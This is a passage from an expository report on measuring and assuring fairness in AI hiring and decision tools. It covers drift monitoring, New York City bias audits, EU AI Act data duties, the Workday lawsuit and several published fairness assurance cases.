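The measures that are easiest to observe are also the ones that can change when the population changes, even if the model treats each kind of person as before. Amsterdam's false positive share was practical for a pilot because it required only investigations of flagged people and a count of all applicants. But a change in that share could come from the model or from the mix of applicants. To tell which, the city also needed outcomes for people the model had not flagged.

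Selective records can also make a bias reinforce itself. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, warns that targeting one group for checks can uncover more violations in that group and so distort the picture of it. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 50 people in each group have broken a rule. Inspectors check 400 randomly chosen people from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 20 and 5 violations. If a developer treats everyone without a recorded violation as innocent, the first group looks four times as likely to break the rule. Using a model trained on these records could then lead to even more checks on that group.

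The usual remedy is to check some people at random, whatever their score. If inspectors examine 500 randomly chosen applicants whom the model did not flag and find problems with 10 of them, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. Comparing groups takes a larger sample. Random checks also burden people whom nobody has reason to suspect, which is hard to justify if the check is a home visit. A reasonable compromise would often be to review existing files with no consequences for the applicant, as Amsterdam did for flagged applications in its first test.

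An employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the screener rejected. The interviewers should not know which applicants were rejected, or they may judge those applicants more harshly. The interviews would give the employer evidence about suitable women whom the screener missed, which performance reviews of existing staff cannot provide.

### Drift after deployment

A model can become less fair when its applicants or the staff who use it change, even if its code stays the same. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, notes that fairness can deteriorate while overall performance looks stable. This can happen because a small group's results hardly affect the overall figure, as with children in the pedestrian tests.

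KAISEN monitors gaps between groups with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that detects small changes if they persist. A team chooses a permitted gap k and an alarm level h. After each period t, it measures the gap gₜ and updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k)

The alarm sounds when S reaches h. Suppose the permitted gap is 5 percentage points, the alarm level h is 10, and the gaps in five successive months are 4, 7, 8, 6 and 9 points. S is then 0, 2, 5, 6 and 10, so the alarm sounds in the fifth month. A single month with a gap of 9 points would not have set it off.

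These settings would be too sensitive for a small employer. With 50 suitable men and 50 suitable women a month and a true positive rate of 80% for both, the standard error of the monthly gap is 8 points, so chance would often set off the alarm. The employer could raise h or combine several months, but would then take longer to notice a real problem. KAISEN therefore reports both the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. It describes its work as an initial probe, well short of a validated tool for hospitals.

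*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested the CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, each with a simulated shift after deployment. The models had already received a correction intended to bring a fairness gap below 0.1. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two steps because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the shift, and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to set off the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so the results describe how the monitor behaves but don't measure how often real systems drift.

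Monitoring also depends on outcomes that may arrive late. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of loans, where a lender may wait a long time to learn who defaults. Meanwhile, the lender can watch for changes in the inputs and in the share of applications it approves. If it knows the applicants' groups, it can also compare their approval rates. These checks don't show whether the decisions are still right, but a sudden change is a reason to investigate before the lender knows who defaulted.

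For the resume screener, an alarm should be a defeater for the claim that true positive rates are within five points, and the assurance case should say in advance who responds to it. That person needs the authority to suspend the screener and a fallback whose error rates the employer has measured. Otherwise, applicants may move from one biased process to another.

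## Audits and records required by law

Developers and employers can usually decide whether to test a model for discrimination. A few laws make testing mandatory for some systems, but they require very different evidence. New York City requires some employers to publish a comparison of selection rates, while the European Union will require developers to examine their training data.

### New York City's Local Law 144

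Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The audit has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

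People usually judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American federal guidelines. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
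|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary resume screener, first test | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Career-gap model | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |

The screener barely satisfies the rule, and the career-gap model clearly fails it. The ratio can be calculated without labels, and it exposes a model that formal verification would certify as individually fair.

### Employers that publish no audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. The search took place only four months after the law took effect and mainly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates. A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, still found audits for only about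 2% of Fortune 500 companies by November 2024.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers using the same screener can therefore have different obligations. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues' questions said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law.

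Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because those results could help a rejected applicant sue. Some auditors interviewed for a related study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published audits therefore probably show better results than audits overall, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much hiring tools discriminate in general.

The city has done little to find missing or faulty audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test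 calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier, smaller collection that Wright and colleagues studied, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If an audit has 23 ratios and each independently has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is about 40%.

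All of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them all.

An audit may use little or no data from the employer that posts it. Three-quarters of the audit reports used records from real hiring, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that advances the top 5% of candidates can rely on an audit whose data comes mostly from employers that advance half. Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors created this data by generating applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits contain no evidence about the tool.

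Missing demographic data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

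Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 450/1,200, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08.

In audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the bottom of this range was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. This is close to a worst case, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%. Even at 28%, a published ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence.

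Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city lets the auditor decide many things, including how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes adding criteria for the employer's governance and risk assessment, because the numbers alone are not enough. Adding these criteria would bring the audit closer to an assurance case.

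### What the impact ratio misses

Even a complete and honest audit does not show who was qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 40 men and 60 women are suitable, and a screener shortlists 40 suitable people of each sex. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but every suitable man gets an interview while a third of suitable women do not. A low ratio can also be justified, so an auditor needs error rates based on trustworthy labels to interpret either a ratio of 1 or a low one.

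The ratio can also make a large difference in rejections look small. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which is above 0.8, but the tool rejects women five times as often as it rejects men.

For scoring tools, the comparison at the median may miss a gap at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores form bell curves of the same width, and women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it interviews 12.2% of men and 7.8% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.64.

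The four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size. If a tool selects half of a large group and gives each person in a group of ten the same chance of selection, there is a 17% chance that it will select three or fewer of the ten, which puts their ratio below 0.8. The city tries to limit this problem by letting auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. A group that makes up 1.9% of 100,000 applicants has 1,900 people, enough to estimate its selection rate to within about two percentage points.

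In an assurance case, a Local Law 144 audit can support a narrow claim about selection rates if it uses the employer's own data and cut-off and few people's demographic attributes are missing. A low impact ratio is a reason to investigate, but a high ratio cannot support a claim that suitable people have an equal chance of being selected.

### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers an earlier stage, when the developer prepares the data. The Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A developer can argue that some listed systems do not pose a high risk, but not those that profile people, as a resume screener does. This leaves less discretion than New York's definition.

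Article 10 sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. Several of them would raise useful questions about the screener.

| Duty in Article 10 | Question for the resume screener |
|---|---|
| Manage how people collect and label the data | Who marked past applicants as suitable, and on what instructions? |
| State what the data should measure | Do managers' past decisions measure ability to do the job? |
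| Examine the data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination | Did managers reject suitable women more often, and which inputs are proxies for sex? |
| Act to detect, prevent and reduce that bias | Did blind relabelling or a change of inputs reduce the gap? |
| Identify gaps in the data | Which groups have too few records? |

These questions cover label bias, which an impact ratio cannot measure. However, Article 10 does not specify a method or a permitted gap between groups. A developer could count the men and women in the data, find a reasonable balance and call this an examination for bias. The count would miss biased labels, which often did more damage than a shortage of records in experiments by Ceccon and colleagues.

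The Act also requires technical documentation, including test reports and the measures the developer used to check for discriminatory impacts. But developers of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance and do not have to publish this documentation. A regulator may therefore have better evidence than a New York job seeker, but only if it requests the documentation and knows what it should contain.

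Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. This would apply to a screener that updates itself every month from the results of people it shortlisted, but perhaps not to one that the developer retrains by hand once a year. Article 10 helps to cover the second case, because it requires developers to examine data for bias, especially data that a system's earlier outputs have influenced.

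### Sensitive data and the new dates

European data protection law places special restrictions on the use of some protected attributes that developers need for bias checks, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use the restricted data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access, keep the data from other organisations, record why they need it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

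The deletion rule protects privacy, but it complicates later testing. A developer that has deleted its data on applicants' ethnicity cannot repeat the comparison on the same people after retraining the model. It has to plan for a new test sample, or run the old and new versions side by side before it deletes the data.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in 2026 extended the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* explains that the European Commission had proposed a new Article 4a for this purpose. Permission to use the data does not help a developer whose applicants never disclosed it.

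The same amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products that already have their own safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

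As of December 2026, the EU AI Act does not yet require developers of hiring tools to examine their data for bias. When that duty begins, many systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore be using an old screening tool in 2028 without the evidence that Article 10 describes, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply to its hiring decisions.

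### Standards on bias

Since Article 10 leaves the method open, developers will probably turn to technical standards. Under the Act, developers are presumed to meet a legal requirement if they follow a European standard that covers it and that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. At the end of 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Delays to such standards were a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

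ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, explains sources of bias and describes fairness measures, including comparisons of selection and error rates. It contains no requirements, so a developer cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, covers how to treat unwanted bias at each stage, from planning to use, in models that classify people or predict numbers.

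IEEE 7003, which the engineering association IEEE published in January 2025, describes a process for managing bias. The developer identifies the people a system affects, checks how the data represents them, and watches for changes after release. It records its decisions in a "bias profile", which would be a convenient source of evidence for an assurance case.

None of these documents sets a general limit on the gap between groups. Following one can support a claim that a team looked for bias sensibly, but a claim that a screener's true positive rates are within five points of each other across groups still requires testing the screener.

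### Disparate impact in the United States

Disparate impact in American law is close to indirect discrimination in British law. In both countries, a rejected applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. An American employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop using this theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* also notes that the EEOC's guidance on assessing hiring algorithms for such effects was later deleted. The order does not repeal the laws Congress passed, and applicants can still sue. But federal investigators can demand records that applicants cannot easily get, so their withdrawal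 makes discrimination harder to uncover. It also weakens Local Law 144, because employers have less reason to fear that a low published ratio will lead to a federal investigation.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 ban the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). They also forbid using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. This is an unusually direct rule about learned correlations, but it covers only one proxy, and Illinois does not require an audit that would find others.

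California's employment regulations, as revised in October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A court can also consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the test was, and how the employer responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test properly, though the regulations don't prescribe a measure of bias. An expert could recalculate selection rates from the records years later if the records include people's protected attributes.

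### The Workday case

The leading American lawsuit over AI hiring tools shows why those records matter. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. His resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race. They allege that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces and can reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

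On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the amended claims to go ahead. One is that Workday's software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. In the career-gap example, the same kind of proxy indicated sex rather than illness. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is true, it does not answer the claim, because a model can treat an employment gap as a qualification and still disadvantage people who have been ill.

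Lin also held that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening applicants, even though its customers make the final decisions. Maatman, Brown and Underwood set out her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. For procedural reasons, she dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. At this stage the court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that the software discriminated against anyone.

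In September the plaintiffs asked to represent applicants nationwide as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over contained no ages. If so, the expert had no direct way to calculate even a simple selection rate for applicants over 40. A New York audit would not have helped, because it does not have to cover age.

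Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections even if the features had doubled the rejection rate. A useful comparison would need the outcomes of all applicants, including successful ones, at both kinds of employer. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

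### Britain's public sector equality duty

In Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty also covers private organisations when they carry out public functions, but an ordinary private employer only has to avoid discriminating. British law does not require a bias audit with a set formula.

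In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The police had used software that compared faces in public places with a watchlist. The manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential, and the police had not satisfied themselves in any other way that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court ruled that the police had breached the duty, although it did not find that the software was biased.

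Under this ruling, a public body can break the law by failing to check for bias, even if no bias exists. A council that buys a resume screener should therefore obtain test results by sex and ethnicity, or arrange its own test, before using the screener. The duty does not set a required measure or a maximum acceptable gap, so a council could meet it by carefully studying selection rates and still miss a difference in how the screener treats suitable men and women.

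## Fairness assurance cases that have been built

None of these laws requires an assurance case, but several research teams have tried to write one about fairness. Some worked on software being developed for real users, while others published templates or hypothetical examples.

### From examples of unfair treatment to tests

Hauer, Adler and Zweig (2021), in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, start from the difficulty that nobody can write a complete definition of fairness in advance. A group of people can still agree that particular decisions would be unfair. The researchers therefore adapt acceptance test-driven development, a method in which the people with a stake in some software agree on examples of how it should behave, and the developers turn those examples into tests. For fairness, the steps are roughly these:

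1. Assemble a group that includes lawyers, ethicists and data scientists as well as developers and customers. Invite members of every group that might face discrimination.
2. Collect situations that someone might see as unfair.
3. Sort the situations by the fairness measure that would detect them, and record any that no measure covers.
4. Set a threshold for each measure, and check that a system could meet all the thresholds at once.
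5. Write the thresholds as tests, and automate as many as possible.

For the imaginary resume screener, an applicant might describe being rejected after two years at home with a child. The group could then test the screener by adding a two-year career gap to 1,000 real applications. The screener would fail if more than 10 decisions changed.

Hauer and colleagues warn that a measure averaged over everyone can hide errors about a small group. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 10% of 900 suitable men and 30% of 100 suitable women. Its overall error rate is 12%, but it would be 20% on a test set with equal numbers of each. They suggest one threshold for the realistic mix of people and another for the balanced one. Comparing the error rates for men and women directly would be simpler and show the problem more clearly. They also mention combining several fairness measures in a weighted average,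 which seems unwise because a good result on one could cancel out a bad result on another.

The tests support a top claim that the system is "fair enough" for its purpose. In the paper's example, a company wants its job-application system to be fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. That is a questionable goal for a case about discrimination. Rejected applicants often cannot find out how a tool treated them, so a company can discriminate and still face few lawsuits.

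Other sub-claims concern the tests themselves. One is that the group followed a proper process when it chose the measures. Another is that nobody has since published a measure that the group should consider. This second claim can become false even if the system doesn't change, so somebody has to keep checking it.

Hauer and colleagues did not test a system, and they acknowledge that two groups using the method could arrive at different tests. The tests also cover only situations that the participants thought of. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a more systematic way to search for possible unfairness, modelled on the hazard analyses that safety engineers use. Analysts go through every step, person and decision point in a process, list how each could lead to unfair treatment, and rank these hazards by likelihood and impact. They also note differences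 in treatment that are intentional and justified. An employer could use this list to find parts of its hiring process that the examples left out.

### Allocating hospital training posts

*Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Hauer, 2024) describes a trial of assurance cases with rotable, a company whose software schedules hospital placements for medical students and junior doctors. Each trainee has to spend a minimum period in several medical fields, often at different hospitals. The trial was part of fAIr by design, an Austrian research project unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Kaas and colleagues. The project ran from April 2021 to March 2024, with eight partner organisations and five planned use cases, according to the project record of FFG, Austria's research funding agency.

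Interviews with students, doctors and hospital administrators produced seven meanings of fairness.

| Meaning | What people wanted |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Serious consideration of their preferences, and a chance to comment on the plan |
| Stability | A minimum fixed period at each hospital |
| Low waiting times | About the same time to finish training for everyone |
| Long-term planning | Early notice of later placements |
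| Non-discrimination | No disadvantage because of gender, language or personal relations with doctors and planners |
| Transparency | An idea of how the plan came about and who influenced it |
| Control | Statistics on how well the plan meets these requirements |

A developer who looked only for gaps between men and women would have missed six of these concerns. But evidence about those six is of little use in judging whether a system discriminates. A schedule could send women to the less popular hospitals even if it gave every student early notice and a stable placement.

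The team had seven members: two consultants who represented the people affected, two technical experts, two people from rotable, and Hauer as facilitator. Students contributed through interviews but were not on the team. The consultants drafted a sub-claim for each meaning of fairness, then met Hauer every three weeks to merge overlapping branches and make the wording consistent. The technical experts joined later, when the discussion turned to evidence, and rotable reviewed the result. Hauer recommends sessions of two to four people and a facilitator who has not worked on the software, since a developer might be tempted to steer the discussion away from known problems.

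The case had about 20 argument steps, 70 sub-claims and 80 items of evidence, of which about 30 were unique. Many sub-claims must therefore share evidence, so an error in one test report could undermine several of them.

The team found that half of the evidence was unavailable because the software lacked the necessary functions. For example, students could not yet comment on their plans. Around a quarter of the items, such as statistics for students, were not in the company's original plans. The team marked the missing items in colour to guide the remaining development, and rotable planned to revise the case every three months.

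The exercise exposed missing features early enough for the team to build them. Hauer concludes that the method is valuable for writing requirements, but that its usefulness for audits needs more research. The case's details are confidential, so an outsider cannot see how the team divided the non-discrimination claim, or whether anyone compared the placements of men and women.

### Teams with challengers

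*Integrating Fairness in AI Development* (Reisinger and Wazir, 2024) describes the same Austrian project's work with three development teams. It emphasises the role of "challengers", people with or without technical training who point out anything unclear that could lead to unfairness. A challenger might ask the developers of a resume screener why it uses career gaps as an input, a question they may no longer think to ask after months of working with the same data.

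The researchers recommend that the developers and client agree at the start on what fairness means, which risks exist, which tests are feasible and who might run them. The client and developers should also decide which thresholds apply and what they will do if the system misses one. Deciding early how to respond to a missed threshold is especially worthwhile, because close to a release date it is tempting to conclude that the threshold was too strict.

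Some companies found it difficult to learn how to assess data quality and test their models systematically. The companies that most need outside help may therefore find an assurance case hardest to complete. Reisinger and Wazir also caution that the project involved only small companies, start-ups and cultural or non-profit organisations. Larger organisations may manage their data better but have other problems.

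Neither account of the project gives test results for the three teams, so a reader cannot tell whether a challenger ever found a problem that the developers had missed. Both accounts also come from people who helped to develop the project's method. Hauer ran the sessions on hospital placements, and Wazir's company supplied the technical experts.

### Two argument patterns

Other researchers have written argument patterns that teams can adapt. Britain's Alan Turing Institute used workshops to develop a fairness pattern for digital mental health technologies, which it presents in *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*. The pattern has places to describe the system, its context of use and its stakeholders, and it divides the top claim into four arguments.

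| Argument | What the developer has to address |
|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | How the team looked for biases, evaluated them and reduced them, in enough detail for stakeholders to judge whether it covered the right ones |
| Non-exclusion | Whether the design shuts out people with accessibility needs, or leaves some patients with a worse service |
| Non-discrimination | How the system treats protected groups, why the team chose its fairness measures, and how housing, employment or a lack of social support affects users |
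| Equitable impact | Whether the system benefits people, respects their autonomy, gives weight to those in most need, and keeps its benefits over time |

The last argument reflects a distinction between negative and positive duties. An app that helps nobody treats all groups equally, so it could pass a test for discrimination while failing the people it was meant for. An app's benefits can also fade as users get used to its prompts, and its harm can build up, and a test at launch would miss both changes.

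Workshop participants raised a problem with labels. People broadly agree on which mental health outcomes are bad, such as suicide or chronic stress, but recovery means different things to different people. A model trained to predict one version of recovery may mainly serve the users who share that goal.

The Alan Turing Institute describes the pattern as a starting point and warns against using it as a compliance checklist. The pattern does not list every bias, because there are too many for one template. A case based on it will therefore examine label bias or proxies only if the team thinks of them. A team using it for a resume screener should add explicit claims about both.

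*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Zoe Porter and colleagues, has a wider scope. Its top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable overall. The argument is structured around four principles, with transparency in a supporting role: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for human autonomy. The researchers apply the pattern, called PRAISE, to an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre.

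A claim about discrimination would fit most naturally under justice. If a robo-taxi's camera missed children more often than adults, as the pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested did, the evidence would also bear on the claim about avoiding harm. Such a broad argument could help a city decide whether to allow the service. But it needs a separate claim for each vulnerable group, or reviewers could overlook a serious risk to a few pedestrians because of a large benefit to most passengers.

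*E-LENS* (2025) proposes starting ethics assurance from users' requirements instead. The hospital scheduling team took a similar approach with its interviews.

### Predicting hypertension in diabetes patients

Kaas and colleagues outline an assurance case for a research tool that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within about six months. The tool would advise clinicians. The top claim is that the tool is fair, and the lower claims have to define this precisely. One of these is that the tool does not discriminate against patients, and a narrower claim below it concerns marginalised groups of patients.

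The researchers organise their questions about fairness by the project's life cycle, which they divide into design, development and deployment, with four stages in each. In the design phase, for example, a team should show that it included people with different backgrounds and checked where the data came from. In deployment, it should show who monitors the tool and who can start an update.

Going through the stages revealed several choices that the developers would need to justify:

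- They selected 42,000 of the 476,000 available records, and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often.
- When a measurement was missing, they filled it in with the average from other patients.
- They chose four learning algorithms because other diabetes researchers commonly used them.
- They evaluated the model with the default measures of a software package. These were accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for agreement by chance.

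Filling in missing values with averages could harm patients who rarely see a doctor. Suppose the average recorded body mass index is 31, but the true average in a group with many missing values is 35. Entering 31 for those patients would make them look healthier than they are. Missed check-ups could also make their labels wrong.

The default measures, accuracy and kappa, would not reveal these problems because each gives one number for all patients. Kaas and colleagues say that popular algorithms and default measures are not inherently unfair, but that the case should explain why they are suitable. They report no comparison of errors between groups and no change to the model. Their list of questions is good, but the case still has to be completed.

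The researchers also consider fairness to clinicians, whom most fairness measures ignore, and cite an earlier ethics assurance case for voice agents in healthcare to support looking beyond patients. A hospital might expect doctors to monitor the tool without giving them extra time, or blame them when they follow a wrong prediction. These concerns are real, but addressing them fully would not show that the tool works equally well for different groups of patients.

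### Sentiment in financial news

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues went further and tested an existing model, FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial text as positive, negative or neutral. Investors can use such classifications as one signal when deciding where to invest. The concern was that a model might classify news from the richer countries of the Global North more favourably than news from the Global South, which could eventually reduce investment in the Global South.

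The top claim was about fairness between these two groups of countries. The researchers divided the lower claims by component:

- **Data:** the data includes news sources and viewpoints from both North and South.
- **Model:** the results are fair and accurate across regions, analysts can interpret them, and each comes with a confidence score.
- **Interaction:** the developers document the system, follow financial regulations and consult the people who use it.

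The evidence came from a set of Indian financial news with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral items. FinBERT's accuracy was 0.88 in its original evaluation but only 0.57 on the Indian news, where random guessing would score about 0.33. This is a serious warning against using the model for Indian companies, but it does not prove that the region is the cause, because the two datasets may also differ in topics, writing style and how people assigned the labels.

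The researchers then compared groups on three measures, including selection rates and true positive rates, and found no significant differences. They do not report the values or the group sizes, so readers cannot judge how large a gap the tests could have missed. If all the groups came from the Indian data, the comparison could not show whether FinBERT handles Indian news worse than other news, and a model that is wrong 43% of the time for every group would still pass a test of equal accuracy.

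The last test used a single passage about new car registrations, which had fallen by 97% in a month. Its label was negative, but FinBERT classified it as positive with 100% confidence. The passage mentioned Europe, so the researchers replaced "Europe" with other regions, such as Asia and Africa, but the prediction stayed positive. It changed to negative when they removed a sentence about the roughly 1.68 million cars expected to be registered that year. They concluded that the error was a problem of reliability rather than fairness.

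That reading is sensible for this passage, as the large number seems to have misled the model. But one passage cannot support a general claim. If region swaps changed half of all predictions, a single test would find no change half the time. A team would need around 300 independent passages without a change to show with 95% confidence that swaps change fewer than about 1% of predictions. Many of the passages should be borderline cases, because a small influence towards the other answer may have little effect on the output when the model is already 100% confident.

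An unreliable model can also be unfair if it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. If FinBERT misclassifies Indian news much more often than American news, Indian companies could lose investment even though no prediction depends on the word "India". A better test of the top claim would compare error rates on similar, consistently labelled news from several countries.

### Collecting evidence automatically

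Sabuncuoglu and colleagues also built a software tool that keeps the evidence in an assurance case up to date. It draws on data cards, use case cards and model cards, which developers often write anyway. Use case cards describe who will use a system and for what, and model cards summarise a model's purpose, performance and limitations.

A log file for each fairness experiment records the data, the sensitive characteristics, the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, and the value of each fairness measure with its threshold. The tool can copy the results into the cards that support the claims. The researchers were also working on adding identified risks to the developers' list of open tasks. For the resume screener, such a tool could record the true positive rates for men and women after every retraining and warn the team if the gap exceeded five points.

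This addresses a weakness of assurance cases, which can easily fall out of date as a model changes. But the tool can collect only what somebody has measured and written down. The Indian dataset had no documentation of how representative it was, so the researchers had to search its text for names of countries and organisations. The model card format had no field for results by subgroup, so they put those results under general performance.

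Automation can also make weak evidence look stronger. A dashboard might show that the screener passes every test, even though each test compares its decisions with the same prejudiced labels. Someone still has to write and review the warrant for each test, and the team should repeat that review when the system or its use changes.

### An AI reviewer for government tenders

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a case from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract independently, then discuss any differences or ask a third person to settle them. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two scorers.

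The top claim was that the new process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one on relevant measures. Since nobody knows the correct score for a tender, the researchers compared the new process with the existing one. They supported the claim by arguing that a human and the AI were no less consistent than two humans, and that inconsistency stayed below a threshold of 5%.

The evidence came from 200 synthetic tenders, each assessed by a pair of humans and by a human-AI pair. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the human-AI pair. Lee and colleagues concluded that the AI could safely supplement or replace some human review, and recommended continued monitoring of agreement and fairness.

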